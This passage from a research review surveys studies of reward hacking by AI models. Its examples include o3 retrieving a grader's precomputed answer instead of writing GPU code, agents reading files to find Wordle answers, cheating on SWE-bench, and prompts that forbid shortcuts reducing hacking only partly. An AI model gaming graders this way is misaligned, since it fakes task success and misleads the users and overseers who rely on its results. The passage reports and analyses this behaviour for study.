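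Some of the shortcuts are also open to dispute. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidate sets until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer is correct.

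The form of the answer mattered as well as the difficulty of the question. The shortcut rate was only 16% on PHYBench, one of the hardest sets, and 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that short answers such as integers are easier to guess and check than symbolic formulas, which would make the exploit easier to reach. Within individual benchmarks, models still took fewer shortcuts on easier questions.

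The researchers then told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. On a mixture of olympiad and HLE problems, the strictest prompt cut the flagged share from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were correct without a shortcut fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. On olympiad-level mathematics alone, a different prompt raised the share correct without a shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%. Shortcuts had apparently replaced some solutions the models could have found, but few of these were on the hardest problems.

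### Hacking concentrated in particular tasks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, shows that a model's rate of hacking can vary widely between tasks. o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 hacked in every run. For example, when asked to write fast GPU code, it wrote a program that found the answer the grader had already computed and returned it.

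RE-Bench tasks may be harder, but METR also notes that o3 could see their entire scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may suggest the idea of doing so. RE-Bench and HCAST also used different software to run the agent. Part of the difference in hacking rates may come from how METR looked for hacks. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. On RE-Bench, researchers read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had already found hacking, and they found many failed attempts that a search for high scores had missed. Hacking was concentrated in a few tasks, but METR's figures can't establish whether this was because the tasks were hard or because the exploits were easy to find.

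### Longer runs, exploration and hints

Harder tasks often take longer, which gives a model more chances to cheat. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of using the bug in Tower of Hanoi at each move. Its chance of cheating at least once is 7% over the 7 moves of a perfect three-disk solution and 72% over the 127 moves for seven disks, even though its disposition hasn't changed. In Wordle, the hardest level allows the fewest guesses and so gives a model fewer turns in which to cheat, but an agent can still open as many files as it likes before its first guess.

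Exploration can have lasting effects even when the weights are fixed. In another experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played runs of ten Wordle games, with the earlier games kept in memory. After a model had hacked once, it almost always hacked again during the run, because its memory now included a working exploit. A task long enough for a model to discover one exploit can therefore produce many hacks.

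Failed attempts also seem to increase cheating, but by less. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback instead of one, average cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The pass rate on the original tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%.

An extremely hard task may also be a sign that the stated rules are not the real ones. A player with two guesses at Wordle and access to a file system could reasonably suspect that the puzzle is about finding the file. METR similarly suggests that models may treat some evaluations as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If this explains the hacking, instructions that rule out such solutions should stop it. In the text games, forbidding hacks reduced them but didn't eliminate them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports METR's hacking rates on one RE-Bench task as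 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 16 hacks and 19 could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem.

Sometimes o3 did understand what users wanted. After it planned to return the grader's answer in the GPU task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.
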